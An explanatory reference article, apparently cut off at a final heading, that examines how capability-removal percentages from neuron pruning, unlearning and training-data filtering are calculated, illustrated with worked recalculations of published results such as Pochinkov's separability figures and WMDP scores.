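# What Capability Removal Percentages Measure, and Whether They Compare Across Models and Tasks

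## What does it mean to remove a percentage of a capability?

Capability removal means deliberately weakening one of a language model's abilities, such as writing code or answering questions about pathogens, while preserving its other abilities as much as possible. Researchers do this by deleting parts of a trained model, training it further so that it forgets, or keeping certain material out of the training data. They often summarize the result as a percentage. For example, they might say that a method removed 80 percent of a model's coding ability or, as in one early pruning experiment, that coding and general text were up to 65 to 75 percent separable. Here, "capability" means what a model can do in a domain, as measured by its score on a dataset or test that represents that domain.

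To understand what such a percentage is a percentage of, readers need some background on how these models work and how researchers score them.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a comma. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "import numpy as" in a Python program, a good model gives "np" a probability close to 1. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers used in its calculations) to raise the probability of the token that came next.

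Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers on top of each other. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text; in a program, a head might carry information from the line that defines a variable to the line that uses it. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It takes a list of numbers z and computes

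f(z) = W_out · σ(W_in · z + b_in) + b_out

where the W's are grids of parameters, the b's are constants, and σ is a simple function that pushes many of the intermediate values to zero or close to it. Each of those intermediate values is the activation of one feed-forward neuron. Attention heads have intermediate values too, and some researchers treat them as neurons as well.

### Ablation, pruning and unlearning

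Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what it can no longer do. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set portions of the weights in five models to zero and checked the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of responses after damage to attention and in 59.4 percent after damage to feed-forward layers. The mix of symptoms differed, with more vague and off-topic text after feed-forward damage. Roll and colleagues caution that a lesion can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training, so they treat their results as a stress test, not as evidence of what the missing part normally does. The same caution applies to any removal percentage that comes from deletion. A score can fall because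 the capability depended on the missing neurons, or because the remaining ones now receive input they can't handle.

Pruning is deletion for keeps. Engineers usually prune to make a model smaller and cheaper without hurting it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, pruned in order to hurt it selectively. Their method needs a forget set, the data on which performance is meant to fall, and a retain set, the data on which it is meant to stay. In the main experiment the forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. They ran the model on both, recorded each neuron's average absolute activation, and gave each neuron the score

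importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then deleted the top-scoring 2 percent of feed-forward neurons, tested the model on both sets, and recomputed the scores, since other parts of a network can take over from deleted ones. After 50 rounds nothing was left to delete. As a baseline they also deleted neurons at random.

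In the largest model tested from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 billion parameters, code accuracy had fallen by around 35 percent when accuracy on general text had fallen by around 5 percent. Later in the same run, the drops were around 80 percent and 20 percent. The removal percentage therefore depends on where one stops, even for a single model and method.

Machine unlearning is the broader field. It began as a way of removing the influence of particular training records without training a model again from scratch, and, as *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, later spread to memorized text and hazardous capabilities. Most unlearning methods leave every neuron in place and change the weights by further training. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual recipe as a single quantity for training to push down:

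L = λ · L_forget + (1 − λ) · L_retain

In the simplest version, L_forget shrinks as the model assigns lower probability to the forget text, and L_retain shrinks as it predicts the retain text better. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much damage to other capabilities the developer will accept for more forgetting.

### Who reports removal percentages, and why

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, want to know whether models are modular, with separate parts doing separate jobs. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, concluded that individual neurons mainly serve one function. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, pruned the model Mistral 7B, deleting neurons until its next-token accuracy on a chosen kind of text had dropped by about a fifth, then tested it on other tasks. After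 they pruned for biology text, the model's score on high-school biology questions fell to 85 percent of its original value, while its score on high-school European history didn't change.

Safety researchers have the more practical aim of removing dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, because a model that merely refuses to share it can often be persuaded to. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a now-standard test of hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Removal matters more for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters. According to *Deep Ignorance*, existing safety training on such models has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, which is one argument for filtering the training data instead. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*,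 filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33 percent reduction in accuracy on a harmful-capabilities test, measured relative to random guessing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) expresses a filtered model's loss of medical ability as a 7,000-fold slowdown in training compute rather than as a percentage.

### Accuracy, loss and perplexity

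Before anyone can compute a percentage there has to be a score, and three are common for next-token prediction.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token was the actual next token, regardless of how confident the model was. Loss, which does reflect confidence, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 at that position, and one that gives it 1 percent has a loss of 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

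Pochinkov and Schoots report that the intact 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model has a top-1 accuracy of about 70 percent on code and 51 percent on general text, with losses of 1.88 and 2.52. Those losses convert to perplexities of about 6.5 and 12.5 (this reference's own calculation). Code tokens are easier to predict, so the two capabilities have different baselines before anything is removed.

The choice of score also changes how uneven the damage looks. At one point in pruning the 6.7-billion-parameter model, code perplexity had risen 64-fold and text perplexity twofold, a ratio of 32. In terms of loss, the same increases are 4.16 for code and 0.69 for text, a ratio of six (again this reference's own calculation).

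### Absolute and relative drops

Write A0 for the accuracy before removal and A1 for the accuracy after. The absolute drop is A0 − A1, in percentage points. The relative drop is (A0 − A1)/A0, the fraction of the original score that has gone. Here are both for an invented model:

| | Before (A0) | After (A1) | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 70 | 35 | 35 points | 50% |
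| General text | 50 | 45 | 5 points | 10% |

Code fell seven times as far as text by the absolute measure and five times as far by the relative one. Suppose a second model's code score falls from 40 to 16. It has lost fewer points than the first model (24) but a larger share of its score (60 percent). The two measures rank the models differently, and arithmetic alone can't determine which model lost more coding ability.

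In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, a version without the removal solved 90.5 percent of tasks, the released model 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 33.3 percent. The effect of the removal can be correctly described in four ways. By this reference's own calculation, it lowered the score by 9.5 points, took away 10.5 percent of the score, eliminated 16.6 percent of the improvement over K3, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

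A removal figure also needs to be read alongside the change on the retain set. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) paired harmful and harmless uses of the same concepts, taught models both, and then tried to make them unlearn only the harmful ones. It scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer. For a small Qwen model, a standard method (gradient ascent on the forget set, with ordinary training on the retain set) cut the overlap from 0.68 to 0.12 on harmful questions and from 0.70 to 0.09 on harmless ones. These are relative drops of 82 and 87 percent (this reference's own calculation), so the 82 percent mostly reflects damage to the model as a whole rather than selective removal of the harmful uses.

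Before comparing the invented model's 50 percent with a figure for some other model, then, a reader would have to know:

- both models' starting scores, and what each lost on its retain set;
- what score a system with none of the capability would get, which on a four-choice exam is about 25 percent and not zero;
- what deleting the same number of neurons at random would have done;
- how hard the tests are, and whether the easy items or the hard ones went first;
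- how each model splits text into tokens, if the score counts tokens;
- how much the two datasets have in common (programs are full of English comments);
- whether the researchers took the figure at a fixed amount of deletion, at a fixed cost to the retain set, or at whichever step looked best;
- how many questions or tokens lie behind each score;
- whether a little retraining brings the ability back.

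Papers often leave several of these out. Omitting the last is a particular problem for safety claims, because a low score doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge is gone. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites several studies in which targeted retraining recovered what a model had supposedly unlearned.

### How much of a drop is noise?

The number of questions is the easiest item on that list to deal with. A test is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of that sampling wobble, is

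√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 28 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.28 × 0.72/100), or about 4.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 19 to 37 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions with every result. The standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so it is larger than either one. Comparing the two models question by question usually reduces it, but that requires the individual answers.

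The 28 percent comes from a real case. When Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman pruned Mistral for code, its score on abstract algebra rose to 118 percent of baseline. Their results give only percentages of baseline, so the 28 is this reference's own reconstruction. All 19 abstract-algebra entries fit whole numbers of correct answers on a 100-question test if the intact model got 28 right. A score of 118 percent would then be 33 right answers, five more than before. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is about 6.5 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

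Next-token scores probably have less sampling error, because they rest on far more data. Pochinkov and Schoots evaluated 100,000 predictions at a time, for which the formula gives a standard error of about 0.16 points at 50 percent accuracy. That estimate is too low, because the formula assumes independent questions and neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. Even so, sampling noise is unlikely to explain a 35-point fall in code accuracy alongside a 5-point fall in text accuracy.

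Small error bars can support the claim that deleting certain neurons hurts code more than text. They are much weaker support for treating the size of that difference as meaningful, for example by calling a model with a gap of 40 more modular than a model with a gap of 30. In the invented model, code fell further than text on both formulas, so the claim of a difference doesn't depend on which one a researcher picks (though random deletion might have produced a difference too). The size of the gap does depend on the formula. It is 30 points in absolute terms and 40 in relative terms, and measuring on a million more tokens wouldn't bring those two figures closer together.

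## How was the 65 to 75 percent separability figure calculated?

The figure comes from pruning experiments that Nicky Pochinkov published online in 2023. Pochinkov deleted neurons from language models in rounds, plotted accuracy on code against accuracy on general text as the deletions accumulated, and converted the area under the curve into a percentage. A year later, Pochinkov and Schoots refined the method, tested it on more kinds of model, and stopped using the percentage. The results are not a guide to current systems, because the models had at most about 7 billion parameters and are all several generations old.

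### The search for a coding module

The experiments grew out of *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022). Participants in a training programme for AI alignment researchers fed ten texts to two OPT models: four news articles from Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. At each layer, they compared the model's activations for different texts using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Towards the final layers, the machine-learning papers produced similar activations, as did some of the code, but the Vox articles showed little similarity to each other. The researchers concluded that they had no strong evidence for or against modularity.

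Similar activations would have been weak evidence of a separate part for coding anyway, because two programs share vocabulary and subject matter whether or not the model has such a part. The researchers proposed a tougher test, removing everything from OPT except the parts responsible for writing code. If that worked, the remaining model would respond to a passage of Shakespeare with code.

In 2023, Pochinkov ran a version of this test in both directions, sometimes deleting the neurons that mattered most for code and sometimes the others. The experiments used several sizes of OPT and Galactica, both model families from Meta. Pochinkov first compared code from GitHub with general text from the Pile, then tried the harder task of separating Python from code in general.

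### How selective pruning chooses neurons

The forget-to-retain ratio that ranks neurons for deletion needs one importance number per neuron for each dataset, while a neuron has a different activation at each of the 100,000 or so tokens in the sample. Pochinkov and Schoots tested four ways of boiling those activations down. Writing z for the neuron's activation at a token, they are:

- frequency, the share of tokens at which z is above zero;
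- mean absolute activation, the average of |z|;
- root mean square, √(average of z²);
- standard deviation, √(average of (z − z̄)²), where z̄ is the neuron's average activation.

All four are based on the observation that most neurons are at or near zero most of the time. A neuron that moves away from zero is presumably passing on some information about the text.

The choice of activation statistic can change which neurons are deleted first. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have activations of 0, 0, 4 and 0 on four code tokens and 0, 0, 1 and 0 on four text tokens. It is active equally often on both, so its frequency ratio is 1 and it doesn't look specialized. But its mean absolute activation is 1 on code and 0.25 on text, a ratio of 4, which would rank it high for deletion. Similarly, a neuron with an activation of 3 on every token has a high mean absolute activation but a standard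 deviation of zero.

In 2023 Pochinkov used frequency for feed-forward neurons. The 2024 paper mostly used mean absolute activation, which performed well most consistently across models and layers. For feed-forward neurons, the choice of measure made little difference in OPT but a considerable difference in Galactica, which suggested to Pochinkov and Schoots that better measures might exist.

The method also works on attention heads, where the "neurons" are the values a head has gathered from other positions in the text, just before it passes them to the rest of the model. These values are often negative, so counting how often they exceed zero isn't useful, and the researchers used the other three measures.

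The researchers deleted a neuron by setting the weights into and out of it to zero, so that it contributed nothing on any input.

Recomputing the importance scores after every round is slow, so Pochinkov and Schoots also tried ranking the neurons once, in the intact model, and deleting from the top of that fixed list. On the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, this shortcut did slightly better at first, by a margin close to statistical error. It worked poorly later in the run, when code accuracy rose again as more "code neurons" were deleted. Pochinkov thought in 2023 that small batches gave the best view of the early stage of pruning, which is the stage that matters in practice, but used large batches for most of the experiments because they were faster. The computing time available therefore had some influence on the final percentages.

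### From a curve to a percentage

Each round of deletion yields a text accuracy and a code accuracy, both expressed as fractions of the intact model's score. On a graph with text accuracy on the horizontal axis and code accuracy on the vertical axis, the model starts at the top right corner, (1, 1), and moves towards the bottom left as pruning continues. Pochinkov called this path a pruning trajectory.

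If every deleted neuron were equally useful for code and text, the path would be a straight diagonal. If code and text used entirely separate neurons, the path would go straight down as the code neurons were deleted, then left along the bottom of the graph once no coding ability was left. Real paths curve below the diagonal, between these two extremes.

The area score measures the sag. It is the area under the trajectory, scaled so that the diagonal scores 1. Perfect removal of code scores 0, and the reverse, in which the model loses all its ability with text before any of its ability with code, scores 2. Pochinkov found this awkward to explain quickly and converted it:

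separability percentage = 100 × |1 − area|

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so areas of 0.3 and 1.7 both give 70 percent.

Pochinkov took some inspiration from measures of inequality, and the formula matches the best-known one, the Gini coefficient. To calculate it, economists plot the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 percent of a population, the poorest 20 percent and so on, then take twice the area between that curve and the diagonal. The separability percentage is the same calculation with accuracies on the axes.

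A score of 50 percent therefore means that the trajectory encloses half of the maximum possible area. It doesn't mean that half the neurons serve only code, or that someone could remove half of the model's coding ability without harming its other abilities.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The summary and the conclusion of Pochinkov's write-up agree about code and general text. They give different ranges for Python:

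| Comparison | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | 45–65% | 65–75% |
| Python and code in general, from the summary | 0–20% | 20–35% |
| Python and code in general, from the conclusion | under 10% (125 million parameters) | 25–35% (6.7 billion parameters) |

The two Python rows may be compatible, since the conclusion mentions only the smallest and largest model sizes, and the models in between could account for the wider ranges in the summary. Even so, a quoted Python figure is ambiguous unless the writer says which row it comes from.

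The areas provide another check on the figure. For code and general text, Pochinkov described them as typically 0.3 to 0.7 in one direction and 1.4 to 1.7 in the other, which convert to 30 to 70 percent and 40 to 70 percent (this reference's own calculation). These ranges are consistent with Pochinkov's wording, "up to" 65 to 75 percent, which describes the best results rather than the average. For Python the areas stayed between 0.7 and 1.3, which is at most 30 percent, not 35. That five-point difference hardly matters in a rough indicator, but it would matter to someone using the indicator to decide which of two models is more modular.

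Pochinkov also found that feed-forward neurons were easier to separate than attention neurons, and tentatively suggested that attention does more general work while feed-forward layers are more task-specific. Some trajectories were far from smooth. Accuracy sometimes rose after a round of deletion, and the smallest models stayed for a while at about 30 percent on a lenient test that counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten guesses. The formula still gives a number for these trajectories, but that number is less simple to interpret.

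One reader replied that an attempt on smaller models the year before to separate toxic comments from Wikipedia text had made little progress. The reader also suspected that developers could make models much more modular, without giving up much, by giving modularity some weight during training.

### The 2024 paper and the maximum gap

*Dissecting Large Language Models*, a poster by Pochinkov and Schoots for a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presented selective pruning as a method of unlearning. The full paper, which followed in 2024, added three kinds of model: Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI; RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one; and vision transformers, which classify images. It also filtered code out of the Pile, which the poster had not done.

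To compare pruning methods they used the maximum gap. At each of the 50 rounds they subtracted the drop in text accuracy from the drop in code accuracy, and they reported the largest difference in the run:

| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

These figures are almost certainly differences between relative drops, not between raw accuracies. The intact OPT model predicted 70.5 percent of code tokens correctly, so a gap of 59.6 raw points would require code accuracy to fall below 11 percent with no loss in text accuracy. No trajectory in the paper comes close to that.

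In OPT, feed-forward pruning was more than twice as selective as attention pruning. In Pythia, the two were about equally selective. Pochinkov and Schoots describe feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective there, but attention pruning is ahead by 0.4 points in their figures. Deleting whole attention heads worked worse than deleting individual feed-forward or attention neurons in all three models they tried it on.

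Selective pruning did very well on the narrower task of making a vision transformer forget one of the 100 categories in a standard image set. Accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9 percent to zero, while accuracy on the other categories fell only from 89.8 to 89.4 percent. Accuracy on mushrooms fell from 94.7 to 3 percent, with a similar drop on the other categories. Forgetting one category is a much smaller task than forgetting how to program, so these results don't suggest that coding ability could be removed as cleanly.

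The researchers also tried to remove toxic language. They pruned GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, until its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 18.0 to 18.5. The share of toxic comments it generated fell from 3.5 to 0.3 percent. With Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, one small round of pruning cut toxic output from 1.5 percent to zero and lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, from 33.6 to 33.0 percent. But after two rounds, each deleting half a percent of the neurons, the MMLU score could drop to zero and perplexity could pass 100,000. Measured toxicity was still very low at that point because the model was producing garbled text.

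Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that deleting neurons is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than methods that might only cover it up. They didn't test how quickly a pruned model relearns what it lost, because of the cost of retraining.

### One curve, three numbers

The 2024 paper gives enough information about the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to sketch a trajectory and see how the measures relate. In terms of what remained, with text first, its drops of 5 percent on text with 35 on code, and of 20 with 80, are the points (0.95, 0.65) and (0.80, 0.20). The intact model is at (1, 1). Suppose that the fully pruned model ends at (0, 0), and join the four points with straight lines. The area under them breaks into three strips (this reference's own calculation, like the others under this heading):

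| Text accuracy remaining | Width of strip | Average code accuracy remaining | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.064 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.185 |

The area under a straight diagonal is 0.5, so doubling the total area puts it on Pochinkov's scale, where the diagonal equals 1. The result is 0.37, which gives a separability of 100 × |1 − 0.37| = 63 percent.

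This is close to the range Pochinkov reported for larger models, but it isn't a replication, because the text data differed and four points only roughly approximate a run of 50 rounds. The area of the widest strip is also mostly a guess, since it depends on how code accuracy falls after text accuracy has dropped below 80 percent of its original value. The result would be 79 percent if code accuracy went to zero immediately after that point, and 47 percent if it stayed at 0.20 until the very end. This strip takes up four fifths of the horizontal axis, even though hardly anyone would want to use a model that had lost more than a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text.

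The same sketch yields two other figures that someone could reasonably report as the amount of coding ability removed or separated:

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at a fixed cost | 35% of code accuracy, for 5% of text accuracy | How much can a developer remove for an acceptable amount of collateral damage? |
| Maximum gap | about 60 points | How far apart are the two scores at the most favourable stopping point? |
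| Separability percentage | 63% | How lopsided is the damage over the whole run, from intact model to wreck? |

A developer planning to release a pruned model needs to know how much of the capability is removed at a fixed loss of text accuracy, because users will notice that loss. The maximum gap lets the researcher choose the stopping point after seeing the results, but the best point may involve an unacceptable loss of text accuracy, and here it comes after a fifth is gone. The separability percentage needs no stopping point, but it describes a whole series of pruned models, most of which are useless.

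The last two numbers are close in this example because of the trajectory's shape. If the trajectory had only one corner, at (0.80, 0.20), its separability percentage would be exactly 60, the same as its maximum gap. The extra point at (0.95, 0.65) adds the other 3 percentage points. A curve that stayed as low as possible along its whole length, without exceeding a gap of 60, would score 84 percent.

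Early pruning of a second model might reduce its performance on code by only 10 percent for a 5 percent loss on text, and further pruning might then take it through the same point as the first model, (0.80, 0.20). Its maximum gap would still be 60 points, and its separability percentage would be 58, only slightly below the first model's 63. But at a 5 percent loss on text, its loss on code would be less than a third of the first model's. The two models would look similar in a table of gaps or separability percentages, but a developer who could accept only a little collateral damage would find them very different.

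### What the figure is good for

In the 2023 write-up, Pochinkov called the area a flawed metric that might serve as a proxy, and warned that the percentage could mislead because equal steps in area needn't correspond to equal steps in modularity. A model that scores 70 percent isn't necessarily twice as modular as one that scores 35. Pochinkov also noted that a better measure would be normalized to how well random pruning does, but used the unnormalized version for the time being. He listed the task as another limitation, since people don't care about next-token prediction for its own sake and a small change in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do.

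Pochinkov's most serious caveat is that the figure depends on the pruning technique as well as the model. In the 2024 results, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model had a maximum gap of 59.6 when the researchers pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. The model and the two datasets were the same in both cases, so the model's modularity can't explain the difference. A high score shows that the method separated code from text fairly cleanly, but a low score could mean either that the two are thoroughly entangled or that the method picked the wrong neurons.

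That dependence is useful for comparing pruning methods. If two methods are run on the same model, with the same data and accuracy measure, then the starting scores, the tokenizer and the overlap between code and text are identical, so a better score reflects a better choice of neurons. Pochinkov used the area this way in 2023 to choose among ways of pruning Galactica, and found that poor choices could be nearly as bad as deleting neurons at random. The rankings hold only for a particular task, though. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to keep code and forget general text instead, mean absolute activation on feed-forward neurons no longer performed best.

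A trajectory also has only two axes, so it can't show damage to anything else. When Pochinkov and colleagues pruned Mistral 7B, they checked many other datasets instead of calculating areas. Pruning that targeted philosophy papers cut next-token accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent of its original value, while pruning that targeted the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78 percent. A graph of philosophy against general text might not have shown this damage.

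Other researchers have since used the method without the percentage. In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) adapted the importance measures to models that handle both images and text, and kept the ratio of forget importance to retain importance. They used it to remove facts about fictitious people and judged the results by accuracy on several sets of questions. Their method ranked first or second among those they compared. This supports using the ratio to find neurons to delete, but it isn't evidence for or against code and general text being 65 to 75 percent separable.

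Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used selective pruning as the baseline for their own methods of removing mathematics and Python skills. They were sceptical of deletion in principle because, in the small Gemma model they examined, two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers. Deleting them to remove one skill would probably damage the other. This example covers only two neurons, but it is consistent with the trajectories, in which some text accuracy was always lost along with code accuracy.

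Li and colleagues' most effective alternative leaves every neuron in place. It records the typical range of each neuron's activations on the forget set, and if a new query produces activations inside those ranges, the system replies only that the query is not valid. They report that on most tasks this lowered performance on the target skill by over 80 percent and on other skills by less than 10 percent. The 80 percent measures how reliably the filter recognizes questions about the target skill, since the model itself can still write Python as well as before. These figures therefore don't show a cleaner removal of the capability than OPT's drops of 80 percent on the target skill and 20 percent on other skills.

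## What should count as nothing removed and everything removed?

A relative drop of 80 percent means a score has fallen 80 percent of the way from its starting point to zero. But on many tests, a model that has completely lost a capability can still get some answers right by guessing, perhaps 25 percent of them. A percentage that ignores this makes the removal look smaller than it is. The percentage can also mislead if the model had hardly any of the capability to begin with.

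### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions on a test and guesses the rest, with a fraction c of its guesses turning out right. Its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k) · c

Solving for k gives

k = (A − c)/(1 − c)

If removal lowers the accuracy from A0 to A1, the share of known answers that the model has lost is (k0 − k1)/k0. The (1 − c) terms cancel, which leaves the chance-corrected drop:

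(A0 − A1)/(A0 − c)

If accuracy on a four-choice test falls from 65 to 45 percent, the relative drop is 20/65, or 31 percent, and the chance-corrected drop is 20/40, or 50 percent. Under the assumptions above, the model could answer 53 percent of the questions without guessing before the removal and 27 percent after.

The correction multiplies the relative drop by A0/(A0 − c), so it matters most for models that start near the floor. On a four-choice test it works out as follows:

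| Starting score | Correction multiplies the relative drop by | Relative drop when the model is only guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | 72% |
| 65% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 40% | 2.7 | 38% |
| 30% | 6.0 | 17% |

A model that starts at 30 percent can lose everything it knew and show a relative drop of only 17 percent.

The division into known and guessed answers is a simplification. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and picks between the other two at random, scores 50 percent without being sure of any answer. Under the formula, a third of its answers would count as known. The value of c is also an approximation, since a broken model that answers "A" to everything scores the percentage of questions whose answer is A. The chance-corrected drop is best read as how far a score has fallen towards guessing, rather than as a count of lost facts.

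### Anthropic's 33 percent

Chen and colleagues used this correction for their filtering result. They ran a classifier over the training documents, removed those it rated as too likely to be harmful, and trained one model from scratch on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered documents. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered one 30.8 percent. With a floor of 25 percent, the reduction is

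(33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 2.9/8.7 = 33 percent

The published figure is therefore correct. The simple relative drop would be 8.6 percent (calculated for this reference, like the other recomputed figures in this section). Neither percentage shows how few questions the unfiltered model could answer without guessing. By the formula for k, that share was about 12 percent, and filtering reduced it to 8 percent.

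The 33 percent reduction is also imprecise because both scores are close to the floor. Chen and colleagues give each score as ±0.4 points without defining the range. If that is one standard error, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 22 to 44 percent. But the usual sampling formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points, even if they used all 3,668 questions in WMDP. That would widen the interval to roughly 13 to 54 percent, although comparing the two models question by question might narrow it. There is fairly good evidence that filtering lowered the score, but only weak evidence that it removed a third of the knowledge rather than a fifth or a half.

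For prose and code, Chen and colleagues needed a different score, because they measured those abilities by perplexity. They used

2 − (perplexity with filtering)/(perplexity without filtering)

An unchanged model scores 1 on this scale, as it does on the chance-corrected one, but a score of 0 means that perplexity has doubled, which is far from a total loss of ability. A model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000, and the pruned OPT model whose code perplexity rose 64-fold would score −62. A score of 0.9 therefore describes a different amount of loss for code than for WMDP. This doesn't affect the main finding that filtering caused no significant drop in harmless abilities.

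### When the intact model was guessing too

Chance correction works badly when A0 is close to c, because the formula then divides by a small and uncertain number. In an extreme case, Mistral 7B's score in abstract algebra rose from 28 to 33 right answers after Pochinkov and colleagues pruned the model for code. The standard MMLU test in the subject has 100 questions with four options each, so guessing gets about 25 right, only about 3 fewer than the model got before pruning.

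The intact model was therefore three questions above guessing. Pruning for code added five right answers, an increase of 18 percent by the simple ratio and 167 percent after chance correction. In the same row of results, pruning for summaries of medical research grants left 25 right answers, or 89 percent of baseline. After chance correction, that pruning would appear to remove all of the model's ability in abstract algebra.

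Both results are probably noise. All 19 scores in the row fall between 25 and 33 right answers, and a model that guessed every answer would usually get between 17 and 33. There is no good evidence that Mistral had any ability in abstract algebra, or that any of the pruning changed it.

Researchers can guard against this by checking that the intact model is clearly better than guessing before they calculate a percentage. On a test of 100 four-choice questions, the model would need at least 34 right answers. Estimating the percentage with useful precision requires a larger test. If the fall in accuracy from 65 to 45 percent were measured on 100 questions, the chance-corrected drop of 50 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 23 to 77 percent. With 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 41 to 59 percent.

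### What a retention ratio leaves out

The floor matters just as much for the abilities a method is supposed to preserve. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, introduced an unlearning method called LOCUS. It swaps activations between matched hazardous and harmless prompts to find the parts of a model that matter most for a hazardous topic, then changes only those parts, while trying to avoid changes that would hurt other abilities. They summarize the damage to other abilities as a retention ratio:

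score after unlearning / score before unlearning

Retention is the modified model's score divided by the intact model's score, averaged over five benchmarks, with the ratio inverted for the one that uses perplexity. If the intact model scored 62 percent on a four-choice test, a model reduced to guessing would score about 25 percent, so its retention would be 25/62, or about 40 percent, even though it had completely lost the ability.

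Das and Roy publish the raw scores, so it is possible to correct them. Three of the benchmarks are four-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage). The table shows how much the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model retained after LOCUS and after plain gradient ascent, which trains the whole model to do worse on the forget set:

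| Test | Gradient ascent, simple ratio | Gradient ascent, above chance | LOCUS, simple ratio | LOCUS, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84% | 75% | 96% | 94% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83% | 70% | 96% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 86% | 79% | 96% | 95% |

LOCUS still does much better than gradient ascent, and correcting for chance widens the gap. On MMLU, gradient ascent removed a quarter of the model's above-chance performance, whereas the simple ratio gives a loss of 16 percent.

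The raw scores also show an error in the published averages. Das and Roy report an average retention of 87.4 percent for gradient ascent on this model, but the five ratios behind it are 84, 83, 86, 85 and 57 percent, which average 79.0 percent. Their average for LOCUS, 95.8 percent, is correct. On the other two models they tested, the LOCUS averages are correct to within a tenth of a point, but those for gradient ascent should also be 8 to 9 points lower. The mistake understates the advantage of LOCUS, their own method.

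For the hazardous knowledge itself, Das and Roy report plain accuracy on WMDP, which leaves readers to allow for the floor themselves. LOCUS brought all three models down to similar scores, but from different starting points:

| Model | WMDP before | WMDP after | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 38.9% | 37% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.7% | 39.9% | 32% | 56% |
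| Phi-4-mini | 56.7% | 40.7% | 28% | 50% |

After correction for chance, every model lost at least half of its above-chance score, whereas the relative drops suggest that most of the hazardous knowledge survived. These percentages describe the score immediately after unlearning. Das and Roy found that retraining restored much of the capability, though more slowly after LOCUS than after the methods they compared it to.

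### Do baseline-relative scores compare across models?

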